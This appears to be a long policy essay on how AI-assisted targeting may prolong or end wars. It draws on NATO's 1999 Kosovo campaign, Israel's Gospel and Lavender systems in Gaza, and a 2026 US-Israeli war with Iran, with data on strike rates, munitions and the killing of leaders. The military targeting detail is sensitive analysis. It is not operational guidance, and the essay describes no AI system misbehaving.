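John Mearsheimer found in *Conventional Deterrence* (1983) that governments were most likely to attack when they thought they could win quickly, and that the prospect of a long war of attrition tended to deter them.

Critics dispute both the history and the role of technology. O'Hanlon's examples are mostly wars that went badly, and he acknowledges that quick victories happen. Israel won quickly in 1967, and most wars between states have been short. Keir Lieber argued in *The New History of World War I* (2007) that German leaders in 1914 expected a long and costly war and chose it anyway. Sadat doesn't fit the theory well either. He had new Soviet anti-aircraft and anti-tank missiles but used them for a limited crossing because he knew Egypt couldn't defeat Israel outright.

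Lindsay doubts that technology decides how wars start or end. Armies had to change their doctrine and industries to make use of gunpowder and aircraft, and the countries that managed it didn't always win. He and O'Hanlon agree that AI won't make victory easy. But a leader can start a war because of a mistaken belief about a weapon, so Lindsay's point about what technology can do does little to weaken O'Hanlon's point about what leaders believe.

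A false hope of quick victory can also prolong a war. Suppose A in the earlier example thinks its chance of winning is 0.9 when it is really 0.7. It will refuse anything below 85, and B will offer at most 75, so they fight until A lowers its estimate. A could discover its mistake sooner if the fighting moves quickly, unless it mostly strikes fixed sites and takes its success there as proof that its estimate was right.

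## Target lists that no longer run out

A government that expects a quick victory usually prepares a short target list. If the enemy doesn't give in, the attacking aircraft get through the list in days. Commanders must then stop or ask political leaders for permission to hit other kinds of target, so a shortage of targets might restrain an air campaign. IE University's *When AI Goes to War* argues that AI weakens this kind of restraint, because human capacity no longer limits how many targets a military can produce. If so, a campaign could continue for years without anyone having to decide to continue it.

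### How a list runs out

Suppose an air force has 2,000 approved targets, strikes 150 a day and adds 10 new ones a day. The list shrinks by 140 a day and lasts about two weeks. If the staff adds 100 a day, the list lasts 40 days, and if it adds 150, the list never runs out.

A force runs out of targets if it strikes them faster than it adds new ones, so a higher tempo can bring the shortage back. A force that starts with 4,000 targets and adds 150 a day will still run out in about two weeks if it strikes 430 a day, which was roughly Israel's pace early in the Gaza war.

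Planners put the most valuable targets first, so strikes achieve less even before the list runs out, and crews start bombing the same sites again. Leaders can see this and ask what the campaign is still for. When new targets arrive every day, the number of daily strikes can stay level while the value of each one drops, and commanders have no reason to go back to their leaders.

Software helps find targets faster, but each target also needs approval, and in the best-documented target shortage, approval was the main constraint.

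### Kosovo, 1999

NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March 1999 to stop its attacks on ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. That evening, US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said, "I don't see this as a long-term operation." According to Benjamin Lambeth's *NATO's Air War for Kosovo* (2001), a RAND study, air commander Lieutenant General Michael Short had 250 to 300 sound military targets but was told to expect two or three nights of bombing and only 90 targets. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Airpower Made It Work* also reports that planners had data on far more targets than the 50 or so the allies approved in advance.

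| Date in 1999 | What NATO did |
|---|---|
| 24–26 March | Struck the first 51 approved targets, 35 of them air defences, over three nights |
| 27 March | Agreed to widen the attacks to military targets further north |
| End of March | Had about 100 approved targets |
| 21 April | Hit state television and the offices of the ruling parties in Belgrade |
| 3 May | Dropped graphite threads on the power grid, cutting electricity to 70 percent of the country |
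| 24–26 May | Damaged the grid severely, cutting power to 80 percent of Serbia |
| Early June | Had 976 targets on file, up from 169 before the war, though not all had approval |

Running out of targets acted as a brake in the sense that it forced a decision. Before NATO first expanded its target list in the Kosovo war, its ambassadors argued for more than eight hours, and the Greek and Italian representatives wanted a pause over Easter. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Assumptions Fall in Kosovo* says that moving to a longer list without first halting the bombing was considered bold. NATO never halted the bombing. The Los Angeles Times' *Will NATO Be Able to Survive the War?* describes governments expanding the list week by week while Greece and Italy asked for an interruption.

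Bombing also continued between those decisions despite the shortage. By the end of the first month, as many as 80 percent of strikes were repeat attacks on fixed targets. Serb crews had repaired some of the sites, but Lambeth mainly attributes the repeat strikes to the small number of approved targets and the wish of NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, to keep bombing. Pilots called it "bouncing rubble". A senior NATO diplomat said the campaign felt as if someone had put it on autopilot.

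Clark then told his staff to find 5,000 targets. They persuaded him that Serbia didn't have that many, so he asked for 2,000, a goal that some planners mocked as "T2K". The staff began nominating places with no connection to Yugoslavia's armed forces, and sometimes a site qualified mainly because it was a safe distance from homes. A commander's quota can therefore fill a list with poor targets even when human planners work without AI.

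After the first week, NATO's ambassadors also gave Clark standing approval to attack broad classes of target, including air defences and troops in the field. The United States, Britain and France kept reviewing politically sensitive targets. Once leaders approve a whole category, a commander can keep striking it without asking them again, even if the staff finds targets slowly.

Lambeth thinks the thin list prolonged the war. In the first week NATO flew about 50 strike missions a night, compared with almost 1,000 a day in the 1991 Gulf War, and he argues that the weak first month convinced Slobodan Milošević he could outlast the bombing. Milošević accepted NATO's terms on 3 June, the 72nd day. By then NATO had widened its targets, its leaders had resolved at an April summit not to lose, and Washington had hinted at a ground invasion, so it is hard to say how much the bigger list contributed.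 Lambeth also advocates using air power in mass. Still, nothing in the record suggests that the shortage of targets brought peace closer.

Better detection might have made the campaign less destructive for civilians. Clark wanted to hit the Serb units that were driving Albanians out, but they hid and dispersed. Short thought that ten flights over Kosovo might find one tank or none, and a radar aircraft couldn't distinguish columns of refugees from troops. If software had reliably found those units, Clark would have had more military targets, and the allies might have felt less pressure to bomb the power stations.

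### Gaza's earlier wars

Israel faced the same shortage in Gaza. +972 Magazine's *A mass assassination factory*, an investigation published with the Hebrew site Local Call in November 2023, drew on interviews with seven current and former Israeli intelligence officials, most of them unnamed. Some said that the air force, striking 100 to 200 targets a day, ran out of targets of military value after three weeks in 2014 and ten days in 2021.

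| Israeli campaign in Gaza | Days | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 22 | 3,400 | 155 |
| 2012 | 8 | about 1,500 | 188 |
| 2014 | 51 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 11 | 1,500 | 136 |
| From October 2023, first 35 days | 35 | 15,000 | 429 |

The 2021 campaign ended a day after the officers say the targets ran out, which fits the idea that a shortage of targets acts as a brake, although Egypt was mediating and Washington was pressing for a halt. In 2014 the fighting went on for another month, which fits the idea badly. In the last four days of that war Israel bombed four multi-storey buildings, the first targets in Gaza that the army publicly described as "power targets". Officers told +972 Magazine that such strikes aim to shock civilians into putting pressure on Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza. Israel, like NATO, had responded to a shortage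 of targets by widening what counted as one.

### The Gospel and Lavender

In 2019 the Israeli military created a targeting directorate with hundreds of staff. RUSI, a British defence think tank, links its creation to earlier difficulty in having enough targets when fighting began. The directorate's Habsora (Gospel) system searches intercepted messages, satellite images and social media for signs of military sites. The NZ Herald reports that it can detect tiny changes across years of satellite images that suggest a new tunnel or a buried rocket launcher. An analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the target bank.

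Lavender lists people instead of places. According to Vision of Humanity, it listed as many as 37,000 Palestinians as possible militants, most of them junior. Fortune (2024) reported that unnamed intelligence officers said they spent only seconds on each name, mostly confirming that it belonged to a man. Fortune noted that it could not verify their accounts.

The Israeli military disputes this description. The IDF (2024) says that neither tool selects targets, that an analyst must examine each suggestion independently, and that an operational commander decides on every strike. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and denies that it is a list of people whom troops may attack. Human Rights Watch (2024), which thinks using the tools risks violating the laws of war, could not document when or where the military used them, or how much it relied on them.

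The two sides disagree mostly about human judgement and legality, and less about speed. In November 2023 the military's spokesperson said that the Gospel let it use automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace". One officer who worked in the directorate told +972 Magazine that staff felt their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. If new targets arrive fast enough, the list stays full whether analysts study each suggestion or merely approve it.

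### From 50 a year to 100 a day

Aviv Kochavi, the Israeli military's chief of staff until January 2023, gave the best-known figure for the rate of target production. He said that the army had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new system, once running, produced 100 in a day. He was describing the 11-day campaign of May 2021, though people often attach the claim to the war that began in October 2023.

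Comparing 50 targets a year with 100 a day, a 730-fold increase, is misleading because it sets the slowest peacetime periods against a war, when drones and analysts concentrate on one small territory. At 50 a year, Israel would have needed more than a century to find the targets it struck in 2014. The low figure probably counts only fixed sites that analysts added to the target bank in quiet years. In November 2022 Kochavi claimed a smaller, twelvefold increase, saying that the intelligence branch now produced as many targets in a month as it once had in a year, according to JNS's *IDF identifies ‘as many targets in a month as it did in a year’*.

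Kochavi's figures also seem to conflict with the officers' account of 2021. The Gospel was already in use, and he said that Israel attacked only half of the new targets, but the officers said they had no worthwhile targets left after ten days. Both statements can be true if many of the new targets were of little value.

In the later war, software seems to have been only one source of targets. Ynetnews' *Seek and destroy* reports that the directorate started with several thousand targets in Gaza and produced about 150 more a day, or about 5,250 over 35 days. Israel struck 15,000 targets in that time, so almost 10,000 must have come from the original list, from troops and aircraft that spotted them during the fighting, or from repeat strikes. The Jewish Press (2024) says that the original database began to shrink and that the AI system then supplied hundreds more targets.

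Changes in the rules also added targets. Half of the 2,687 targets that Israel bombed in the first five days were power targets, compared with nine power targets in the whole 2021 campaign. A security official told +972 Magazine that the army had not regularly marked the homes of junior Hamas members for bombing in the past. Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members, so including their homes created thousands of possible targets, and software made it practical to find them. With the Gospel but the older rules, a military would have run short of targets sooner.

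### Why the Gaza war lasted two years

The war began on 7 October 2023, when Hamas led an attack that killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took around 240 hostages. A ceasefire ended the full-scale fighting on 10 October 2025. By then the war had lasted two years, about 14 times as long as the 2014 campaign, so the idea that endless targets prolonged it has some appeal.

Israel's aims explain the war's length better. In earlier rounds it wanted to weaken and deter Hamas, which a government can claim to have done at any time. This time it set out to destroy Hamas and recover the hostages. Destroying Hamas has no clear end point, since an armed group can recruit, and recovering the hostages required a deal with the group Israel was trying to destroy. Hamas wanted a guarantee that the war was over before it gave up its last hostages, and Israel refused to give one while Hamas survived. Having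 more or fewer targets would not have solved this commitment problem.

Israel also began a ground invasion in late October 2023. An army that occupies streets finds new targets as it moves and doesn't depend on a target bank.

Coalition politics also favored continuing the war, because Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu relied on far-right parties that opposed ending it. One of them, led by Itamar Ben-Gvir, left the government over the January 2025 ceasefire and came back in March, when Israel resumed heavy bombing.

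The pauses are the best test of the target-supply explanation. Israel paused its bombing for a week in November 2023 and for about two months from January 2025, each time in exchange for hostages. It resumed afterwards, so it had not run out of targets. The ceasefire of October 2025 came after President Trump pressed both sides to accept his plan, when Hamas still had fighters and controlled part of Gaza. These cases suggest that leaders could stop when they had a reason to, even with a full target list. A full list probably allowed more bombing than in the earlier wars, particularly in the first weeks, but there is little evidence that it kept the war going.

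### "Practically nothing left to target"

Some leaders still talk as if a war ends when the targets run out. On 11 March 2026, the 12th day of the American campaign against Iran, Trump told Axios (2026) that the war would end "soon" because there was "practically nothing left to target", and that it would end whenever he wanted it to. American and Israeli officials told Axios that nobody had given an internal order about when to stop and that they were preparing at least two more weeks of strikes. Israel's defence minister, Israel Katz, said that day that the war would continue without a time limit.

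The apparent end of the target list did not stop the strikes. By CENTCOM's running totals, American forces struck more than half of the campaign's targets after the president said that hardly any remained. He may have meant important targets, or he may have been trying to calm the oil markets.

Trump's test for ending the war changed within days. Axios' *12 times Trump signaled the Iran war was about to end* (2026) quotes him saying on 13 March that it would end when he felt it "in my bones", and on 23 March that without a deal "we'll just keep bombing our little hearts out". Two of the aims he had announced on 28 February, destroying Iran's navy and its missile industry, imply a target list that can run out, but preventing Iran from ever getting a nuclear weapon does not, because Iran can rebuild. Bloomberg Government's *US and Israeli Endgames for Iran Are Diverging as War Drags On* (2026)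 also found Netanyahu less ready to stop than Trump, who faced unsettled oil markets and midterm elections. The US and Israel could therefore disagree about whether the war's aims had been met, even with the same intelligence.

### Munitions as the next limit

When staffs can nominate targets faster than aircraft can strike them, bombs may run short before targets do. In the first five days of the Gaza war, Israel dropped 6,000 bombs on 2,687 targets, or about 2.2 per target. At that ratio, striking 150 new targets a day would use more than 120,000 bombs a year, over four times the 28,000 munitions NATO used in the whole Kosovo war.

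A bomb shortage seems to have affected Israeli choices. One intelligence source said the military did not want to waste expensive bombs on unimportant people because of the shortage, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). A force facing a shortage can use cheaper weapons or strike less often without ending the war. American forces also switched from scarce long-range missiles to cheaper guided bombs over Iran.

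A campaign that no longer runs out of targets can still run low on munitions, which forces a decision about whether to continue because someone has to pay for replacements or supply them. On the 27th day of the Kosovo campaign, President Clinton asked Congress for almost $5.5 billion in emergency funds, including $698 million for cruise missiles and precision weapons. A legislature that wanted to end a campaign could refuse such a request without reviewing the target list.

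When a country imports its bombs, its supplier has some say in when the bombing stops. In May 2024 President Biden held back a shipment of 2,000-pound bombs because he opposed a full assault on Rafah. Israeli forces went into Rafah that month anyway, using the weapons they had, and Trump released the shipment in January 2025. Because Washington kept sending other arms, the case doesn't show what a complete cut-off would have done.

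Unlike a limit on targets, a limit on munitions also gives the enemy a reason to hold out if it expects the attacker to run short. An attacker can claim to have finished by saying it has run out of targets, but it has little to gain by admitting that it stopped because it ran out of bombs.

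## When leaders are killed and fire is delegated

When an attacker stops, the fighting ends only if someone on the other side can make its own forces stop too. In August 1945, Emperor Hirohito could do this for Japan. Japan still had millions of soldiers overseas, and on the night before the emperor's surrender broadcast a group of officers occupied the palace grounds to prevent it. Hirohito sent members of the imperial family to commanders in China, Manchuria and South-East Asia to confirm that the order was his, and almost all of them obeyed. Some American officials had argued for keeping him on the throne because they thought nobody else could get those armies to lay down their weapons.

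Fast, precise strikes can kill the people who have this kind of authority. An enemy that expects such strikes may also give lower commanders advance permission to fire, known as pre-delegation, and its surviving leaders may then struggle to stop the shooting. The war that began in Iran in February 2026 provides evidence on both problems.

### The deaths in Tehran

American and Israeli strikes killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader since 1989, on 28 February, the first day of the war. The supreme leader commands the armed forces and has the final say on war and peace. The Assembly of Experts, the body of clerics that fills the post, chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba on 8 March, according to War on the Rocks' *What's Going On In Iran?*. The attackers kept killing senior officials, including commanders of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a powerful force alongside the regular army.

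| Official killed | Position | Date in 2026 | Who took over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ali Khamenei | Supreme leader | 28 February | Mojtaba Khamenei |
| Ali Shamkhani | First head of the committee on nuclear talks | 28 February | Ali Larijani |
| Ali Larijani | Head of the Supreme National Security Council and later chairman of the same committee | 17 March | Mohammad Bagher Zolghadr, as head of the council |
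| Gholamreza Soleimani | Head of the Basij, the IRGC's militia | Confirmed 17 March | Hossein Taeb |
| Alireza Tangsiri | Commander of the IRGC Navy | 26 March | Ali Azmaei |

Asia News Network's *Diplomacy pays off* (2026) gives dates for most of these deaths. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Militant Republic of Iran* reports that Mojtaba Khamenei returned Taeb to the Basij post he had held before, although Mojtaba's father had dismissed Taeb from a later job.

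For diplomacy, the most important losses after Khamenei were probably Shamkhani and Larijani. Both had chaired the committee that the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, discusses in the Jerusalem Post's *Iran FM reveals security committee led nuclear talks*. The committee had to approve a deal, and the attackers killed both men in the first 18 days of the war. This doesn't show that either would have made peace sooner. AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, finds it credible that the council's staff pursued their own policies and that the IRGC already dominated its strategic decisions.

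President Trump admitted within days that the strikes had killed people he had hoped to see in power. On 1 March he told ABC News that the attack "knocked out most of the candidates" and that "second or third place is dead", according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Comes Clean on Ultimate Iran Strike Blunder*. Two days later he told reporters that "most of the people we had in mind are dead" (Newsday) and that another group "may be dead also" (Fox News' *Hegseth defends Trump's Iran operation*). He was talking about who might run Iran rather than who might negotiate, and he didn't name anyone, so outsiders can't check whether these people would have been willing to settle. In late April, when Reuters asked whom the United States was negotiating with, he would only say "the people that are in charge now", according to Dawn's *War returns to Iran with Israel, US strikes* (2026).

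It is unclear how much automated targeting contributed to these killings. Modern Diplomacy's *AI Accelerates Warfare In Iran But Raises Urgent Humanitarian Risks* repeats a former Mossad agent's claim that the strike on Khamenei took sixty seconds from decision to action. Even if that is true, the sixty seconds cover only the last step, after someone had found him.

Tempo probably matters more against officials who keep moving. *Operations Epic Fury and Roaring Lion* (Cicurel, Tobin and colleagues, 2026), an update from the American think tank JINSA, reports General Caine's statement that 4,000 of the 13,000 targets American forces struck had "popped up" during the campaign. The Israeli military said that Iranian commanders moved into mobile command posts after losing their fixed ones, and that Israel struck at least one of the mobile posts on 1 April (Iran International, *Israel says it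 struck IRGC ground forces base, mobile command post*, 2026).

### Firing on old instructions

Units that fire only on orders from headquarters stop firing when their communications are cut, but units told to follow a plan until headquarters stops them keep firing. Pre-delegation moves a force towards the second arrangement, so an attacker that destroys command posts may also destroy the means of carrying out a ceasefire. Caine said that American forces had destroyed more than 2,000 "command-and-control nodes" in Iran.

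Faster targeting gives the defender a stronger reason to delegate the authority to fire. If a missile crew has to wait an hour for permission to fire and the enemy can find and hit its launcher in ten minutes, the crew will probably lose the launcher first.

Governments worried about this long before AI. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower secretly authorised some American commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from Washington. *Chaos in Iran's chain-of-command, questions swirl over who really controls Tehran* (Hilotin, 2026) describes how the IRGC split into 31 provincial commands in 2008, each able to fight without orders from Tehran. These commands mainly run ground troops and militia, while a separate IRGC branch runs the ballistic missiles. Iran calls the wider approach "decentralised mosaic defence". Gulf News' *Mosaic defence doctrine* traces it back two decades,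 so automated targeting didn't cause Iran to adopt it. But Israel's killing of many IRGC leaders in June 2025 gave Iran a reason to take it further.

On 1 March, drones hit the Omani port of Duqm and injured a foreign worker. Oman had been mediating between Iran and the United States, so Al Jazeera asked Araghchi about the attack that day. He replied that it was "not our choice". He said Iran's military units were "independent and somehow isolated" and were following "general instructions" given in advance, according to Arab Times' *Iran's military units are acting independently* (2026).

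The quotation is genuine, but Araghchi had an obvious motive to disown an attack on a mediator. He also said that the government had told the armed forces to be careful about their targets, which suggests that it could still reach some of them. Middle East Forum's *Tehran Apologizes for Gulf Arab Strikes as Missile Capability Crumbles*, from a hawkish American think tank, argues that the 137 missiles and 209 drones Iran fired at the United Arab Emirates on the first day were too many for disorganised units acting alone. But units following a prepared plan could also fire a large, coordinated salvo. The salvo's size is evidence against confusion, but only weak evidence on whether Iran had delegated the decision to fire.

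On 7 March President Masoud Pezeshkian said that the interim leadership council had asked the armed forces to stop attacking Iran's neighbours. The National's *It's not clear who is really in control in Iran* (2026) called this hopeful moment fleeting. Middle East Forum's *Inside Iran's Fragmented Decision-Making Structure* reports that Ahmad Vahidi, the IRGC's commander since 1 March, had ordered the attacks on the Gulf states himself. He rebuked Pezeshkian for apologising, and the attacks resumed. If this account is right, the units were following Vahidi's orders while Pezeshkian was promising restraint.

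Some central control also has to survive for a campaign to last. Robert Tollast of RUSI said in the Financial Times' *Military briefing* (2026) that local commanders had a good idea of what to do without orders but still needed some kind of command network. He thought missile crews might be using field telephones or messengers.

### Whether Tehran could stop the firing

The ceasefire that took effect on 8 April tested this. Iran had warned that word of it would take time to reach its units, according to The War Zone's *Questions Loom Over Iran Ceasefire* (2026), and the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, suggested that Iran find a "carrier pigeon".

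Iran fired 155 missiles and drones on the first day of the truce and 14 on the second. The first day's total was close to the average of about 185 launches a day over the previous 39 days, based on figures from Cicurel and colleagues. They think that broken communications and deliberate pressure on the coming talks both played a part. Israel also struck Iran briefly after the truce began, so some Iranian crews may have been responding to that.

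Slow messages alone could cause violations early in a ceasefire. Suppose 30 units can fire, and each has a 90 percent chance of receiving the order to stop on any given day. After one day, an average of three units still haven't received it, and the chance that all 30 have is only 4 percent. That chance rises to 74 percent after two days and 97 percent after three. Some violations in the first two days are therefore almost certain even if every commander is loyal. The other side can't easily tell these from deliberate violations, and if it retaliates, it may hit the communications carrying the order.

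After more than five weeks of bombing and the death of its supreme leader, Iran could evidently still stop most of its launches within two days. So in Iran's case, the strongest version of the worry, that nobody would be left who could order a halt, proved wrong.

On 17 April Araghchi announced that the Strait of Hormuz was "completely open", but the next day the IRGC Navy attacked several commercial ships and declared the strait shut to all vessels. By early May Iran had attacked commercial ships nine times since the ceasefire began, according to Al-Monitor's *Pentagon says Iran ceasefire continues despite UAE attack* (2026). Hegseth said that some IRGC actions went beyond what Iran's negotiators might like. In July, after three Gulf tankers came under fire within a week, American officials said that Iran had blamed "an errant part of their system" (Ynet's *Iran tells US 'errant' forces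 attacked ships in Strait of Hormuz*).

These accounts don't identify any local commander who fired against orders. Blaming one was also convenient for both governments, since Iran could avoid responsibility and Washington could keep talking. But on 11 July the IRGC hit another ship and publicly declared the strait "closed until further notice", as reported in Axios' *U.S. and Iran trade strikes after IRGC declares Strait of Hormuz "closed"* (2026). An isolated crew could not have made that declaration on Iran's behalf. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, April 18, 2026* (2026) had already judged that Vahidi and his inner circle had probably taken control, at least temporarily, of both the military response and the negotiating position.

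Most of the evidence therefore suggests a power struggle among Iran's leaders. Foreign governments were negotiating with officials who could not commit the IRGC to a deal. The killings may have made the struggle worse by removing the one man who had settled such disputes. According to Babel Street's *Iran Conflict Updates* (2026), Mojtaba Khamenei was directing senior commanders to expand their list of retaliation targets by late October, so he seems to have had some control over the military by then.

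### Research on killing leaders

Most of the systematic research concerns insurgents and terrorist groups. Patrick Johnston's *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012) examined 118 attempts to kill or capture insurgent leaders in 90 counterinsurgency campaigns. Success depends partly on luck, so he could compare successful and failed attempts almost as in an experiment. After a success, campaigns were roughly 30 percentage points more likely to end in a government victory, and insurgent violence tended to fall.

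Bryan Price, in *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012), studied 207 terrorist groups from 65 countries between 1970 and 2008. A group that lost its leader in its first year was more than eight times as likely to end as a group that didn't. The effect halved by the time a group was ten years old and disappeared after about twenty years.

Jenna Jordan was more pessimistic in *When Heads Roll* (2009), which covers 298 cases of leadership targeting from 1945 to 2004. She found that 53 percent of the groups that lost leaders collapsed, compared with 70 percent of those that didn't. Large, old and religious groups were the most likely to survive. She later argued that a bureaucracy and popular support help an organisation replace its leaders.

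Jordan and Johnston disagree partly because they make different comparisons. Governments probably try harder to kill the leaders of strong groups, which are likely to last longer anyway, so the tactic would look less effective in Jordan's figures than it is. Johnston largely avoids this problem by comparing successful attempts with failed ones.

Even Johnston's results may not apply to states. A state has the features that helped armed groups survive in Price's and Jordan's studies, often to a much greater degree. The Islamic Republic was 47 years old, with a large bureaucracy and a legal procedure that produced a new supreme leader in eight days. An insurgency can also collapse and leave its opponent in charge, while a state that loses its leaders to air strikes still has an army and territory, and the attacker has nobody on the ground to take over. Johnston's successes were mostly victories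 over collapsing insurgencies, so they provide little evidence on whether killing leaders helps two governments reach an agreement.

*Hit or Miss?* (2009), by Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, compares successful and failed assassination attempts on national leaders from 1875 to 2004. It covers almost 300 attempts, 59 of which killed the leader. Successful assassinations tended to intensify small conflicts, and there was weaker evidence that they hastened the end of large ones. But few of the assassins worked for a foreign government at war with the leader's country, so the successor could usually make peace without seeming to give in to the killers.

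### Whether successors can concede

Removing a hardliner can make peace possible if he was the main obstacle to it. Angolan troops killed the rebel leader Jonas Savimbi on 22 February 2002, and his movement signed a ceasefire six weeks later, ending a 27-year civil war. Joseph Stalin's death on 5 March 1953 had a similar effect on a war between states. The new Soviet leaders decided within two weeks to seek an end to the Korean War, and the two sides signed an armistice in July. A campaign that kills leaders quickly might also frighten their successors into settling.

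Supporters of the 2026 strikes can point to changes in Iran's behaviour. Ali Khamenei had publicly rejected direct talks with Trump's government, and the talks in February 2026 were indirect. Six weeks after his death, Iranian and American delegations negotiated for 21 hours in Islamabad. In June the two presidents signed a memorandum that halted the fighting for a few weeks. On 7 April Trump had described Iran's new leaders as "less radicalised minds". However, the bombing and the threat of more had also put Iran under great pressure, and Khamenei had not been an obstacle to stopping the war in June 2025, when his government accepted a ceasefire after 12 days.

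The opposing argument is that successors can't risk looking weak. Mojtaba Khamenei is the old leader's son, so he isn't the kind of outsider who tended to end wars in Weisiger's data. The attack that killed his father also injured him. Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, the speaker of parliament, and other IRGC veterans campaigned for Mojtaba's election, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Evening Special Report, March 16, 2026* (2026).

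Politicians who wanted a deal faced hostility at home. *Iran's hardliners warn of a 'coup' as US truce comes under pressure* (Salem, 2026) reports that when Pezeshkian walked beside Ali Khamenei's coffin in July, some mourners chanted "death to the compromiser" at him. A president who signs an agreement with the government that killed Khamenei is easy to accuse of betrayal, a problem Stalin's successors didn't have because he died of a stroke.

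By August the Iranian leadership had split, and the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, August 21, 2026* (2026) judged that Vahidi's faction, which opposed any concessions, was the stronger. Pezeshkian said it would be better to end the war now. Ghalibaf, who had served in the IRGC and backed Mojtaba Khamenei, warned that a hungry country couldn't endure, whatever its military strength, so being close to the dead leader didn't make every successor unwilling to settle. In October Mojtaba Khamenei was still insisting on Iran's conditions for ending the war, according to *Leader puts premium on fulfillment of Iran's conditions for ending war* (2026) from Press TV, a state broadcaster.

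This evidence favours the second argument, at least for Iran. It can't prove that the killings prolonged the war, since nobody knows what Ali Khamenei would have accepted in 2026, and the IRGC was already powerful before he died.

### Leaders in hiding

Enrique Dans, a technology scholar writing for the think tank CEPA, argues that leaders who know they may be personal targets will hide, disconnect and delegate to ever smaller and more opaque circles. He expects this to produce paranoia, which seldom makes leaders moderate. His article offers no data, but much of what happened in Iran fits his argument. On 17 March the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, vowed to hunt down Mojtaba Khamenei, who has not appeared in public since the war began. In July Araghchi said he had never met Khamenei and that hardly anyone else had seen him. Unnamed sources told Iran International that the IRGC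 had put a security perimeter around the core of power and was blocking the president's appointments (*IRGC takes de facto control of Iran government amid deepening power struggle*, 2026).

His injuries may explain his absence just as well as fear does. Either way, his absence makes diplomacy harder. An analyst quoted by the German broadcaster DW said it allowed rival groups to claim to speak for the leadership. Messages also travel more slowly if a leader avoids telephones, since a courier who needs 12 hours each way adds a day to every exchange.

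A small circle can sometimes decide faster, though. Araghchi said that six officials, including himself, Pezeshkian and Ghalibaf, made decisions on the June memorandum "on the spot" because it was hard to communicate with the top. They reached a wartime agreement without waiting for a leader in hiding. But the IRGC was attacking ships again within weeks. When Oman proposed on 11 July that both shipping lanes reopen, the Iranian delegation couldn't approve the plan and took it back to Tehran. That day the IRGC hit a ship using one of those lanes.

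## Whether political leaders can keep control of a running campaign

In Iran, the officials who negotiated could not give orders to the forces that were firing. An attacker can have a milder form of this problem. Its leader is alive, in office and legally in command, but the campaign may move too fast for anyone's orders to shape it.

Political control of a campaign consists of four abilities. Leaders can set the campaign's aims and limit what their forces may strike, where, and with which weapons. They can also find out what those forces are doing and what the strikes have achieved, and they can stop the campaign. A leader may keep some of these abilities and lose others. In 1991, for example, President George H. W. Bush stopped a campaign easily, although he had poor information about what it had achieved.

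Operational momentum is the tendency of a military operation to continue along its plan after the political reasons for it have changed. From outside, a campaign that leaders have lost control of through momentum looks the same as one they have chosen to continue.

### How a high tempo could weaken each ability

Leaders lose control of a campaign's limits most easily, because reviewing targets takes time. A defence minister who spends an hour a day on approvals and three minutes on each target can review 20 targets a day. That is 40 percent of the targets if the campaign makes 50 strikes a day, and 4 percent if it makes 500. In the 1960s President Johnson and a few advisers chose many of the targets in North Vietnam over lunch on Tuesdays, but no government could do that for 500 targets a day. Leaders therefore approve categories of target, as NATO governments did during the Kosovo war, and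 leave individual targets to commanders.

Approving a category of targets can be a careful decision, since a government can think harder about one rule than about 500 separate cases. Problems arise when circumstances change and nobody reviews the rule. For example, an approval for "air defences" given in the first week still covers a radar beside the enemy's foreign ministry in the fourth week, when a mediator is visiting.

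Strikes can drift from a leader's aims in a similar way. Targeting software ranks targets by importance, which depends on what the campaign is for. If a president decides in the second week that the strikes should push the enemy into talks instead of destroying its missile force, launchers will stay at the top of the list until someone changes the criteria. Staff who defer to the ranking may not notice the mismatch. Feldstein told O'Connor that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that the systems don't address whether more strikes bring strategic success. Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan, an American officer, argues in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) that analysts need to know when to question a machine's recommendation. But software can also help leaders who change their minds, because it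 can re-rank a list within minutes of a change in the criteria, while staff working by hand might need days.

Leaders' knowledge falls behind when strikes outpace assessment. If assessing damage takes two days and a force strikes 400 targets a day, leaders always lack results for the latest 800. A faster tempo also lets more errors accumulate before anyone catches them. Suppose outdated data cause one wrong strike in 200 and staff need five days to trace the fault. In that time, the force would make about one such mistake at 50 strikes a day and about 12 at 500. Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that targeting might move faster than people can authenticate targets.

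Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the answer afterwards. Nearly nine months after the strike on the school in Minab, the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, criticizes the lack of any American rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. But leaders may know more than they publish, and software can speed up reports as well as strikes. Brennan notes that AI cut the time needed to get threat intelligence to some American cockpits from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. Lewis complains that militaries rarely ask for features that would help them prevent civilian harm.

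Pausing a campaign can look more harmful than it is. A military staff can state quite precisely what the enemy would gain from a pause, such as the number of launchers it could repair in three days, but nobody can put a similar figure on the chance that the pause will lead to talks. A leader who has to weigh the two will often continue the campaign, and a system that updates the military figure every morning makes that more likely.

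Military staffs also give leaders reasons to stop a campaign. In July 2026 Admiral Cooper warned officials in Washington that his forces had few designated targets left in Iran, according to Axios reporting that O'Connor cites. American forces were still carrying out limited raids in November, so the leaders who continued the campaign apparently knew that few targets remained.

Leaders had trouble controlling the momentum of their own forces long before computers chose targets, and three older campaigns offer better evidence of how that momentum works.

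### July and August 1914

In *War by Timetable* (1969), the historian A. J. P. Taylor boldly claimed that military plans had taken over from politicians, writing that the First World War was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables".

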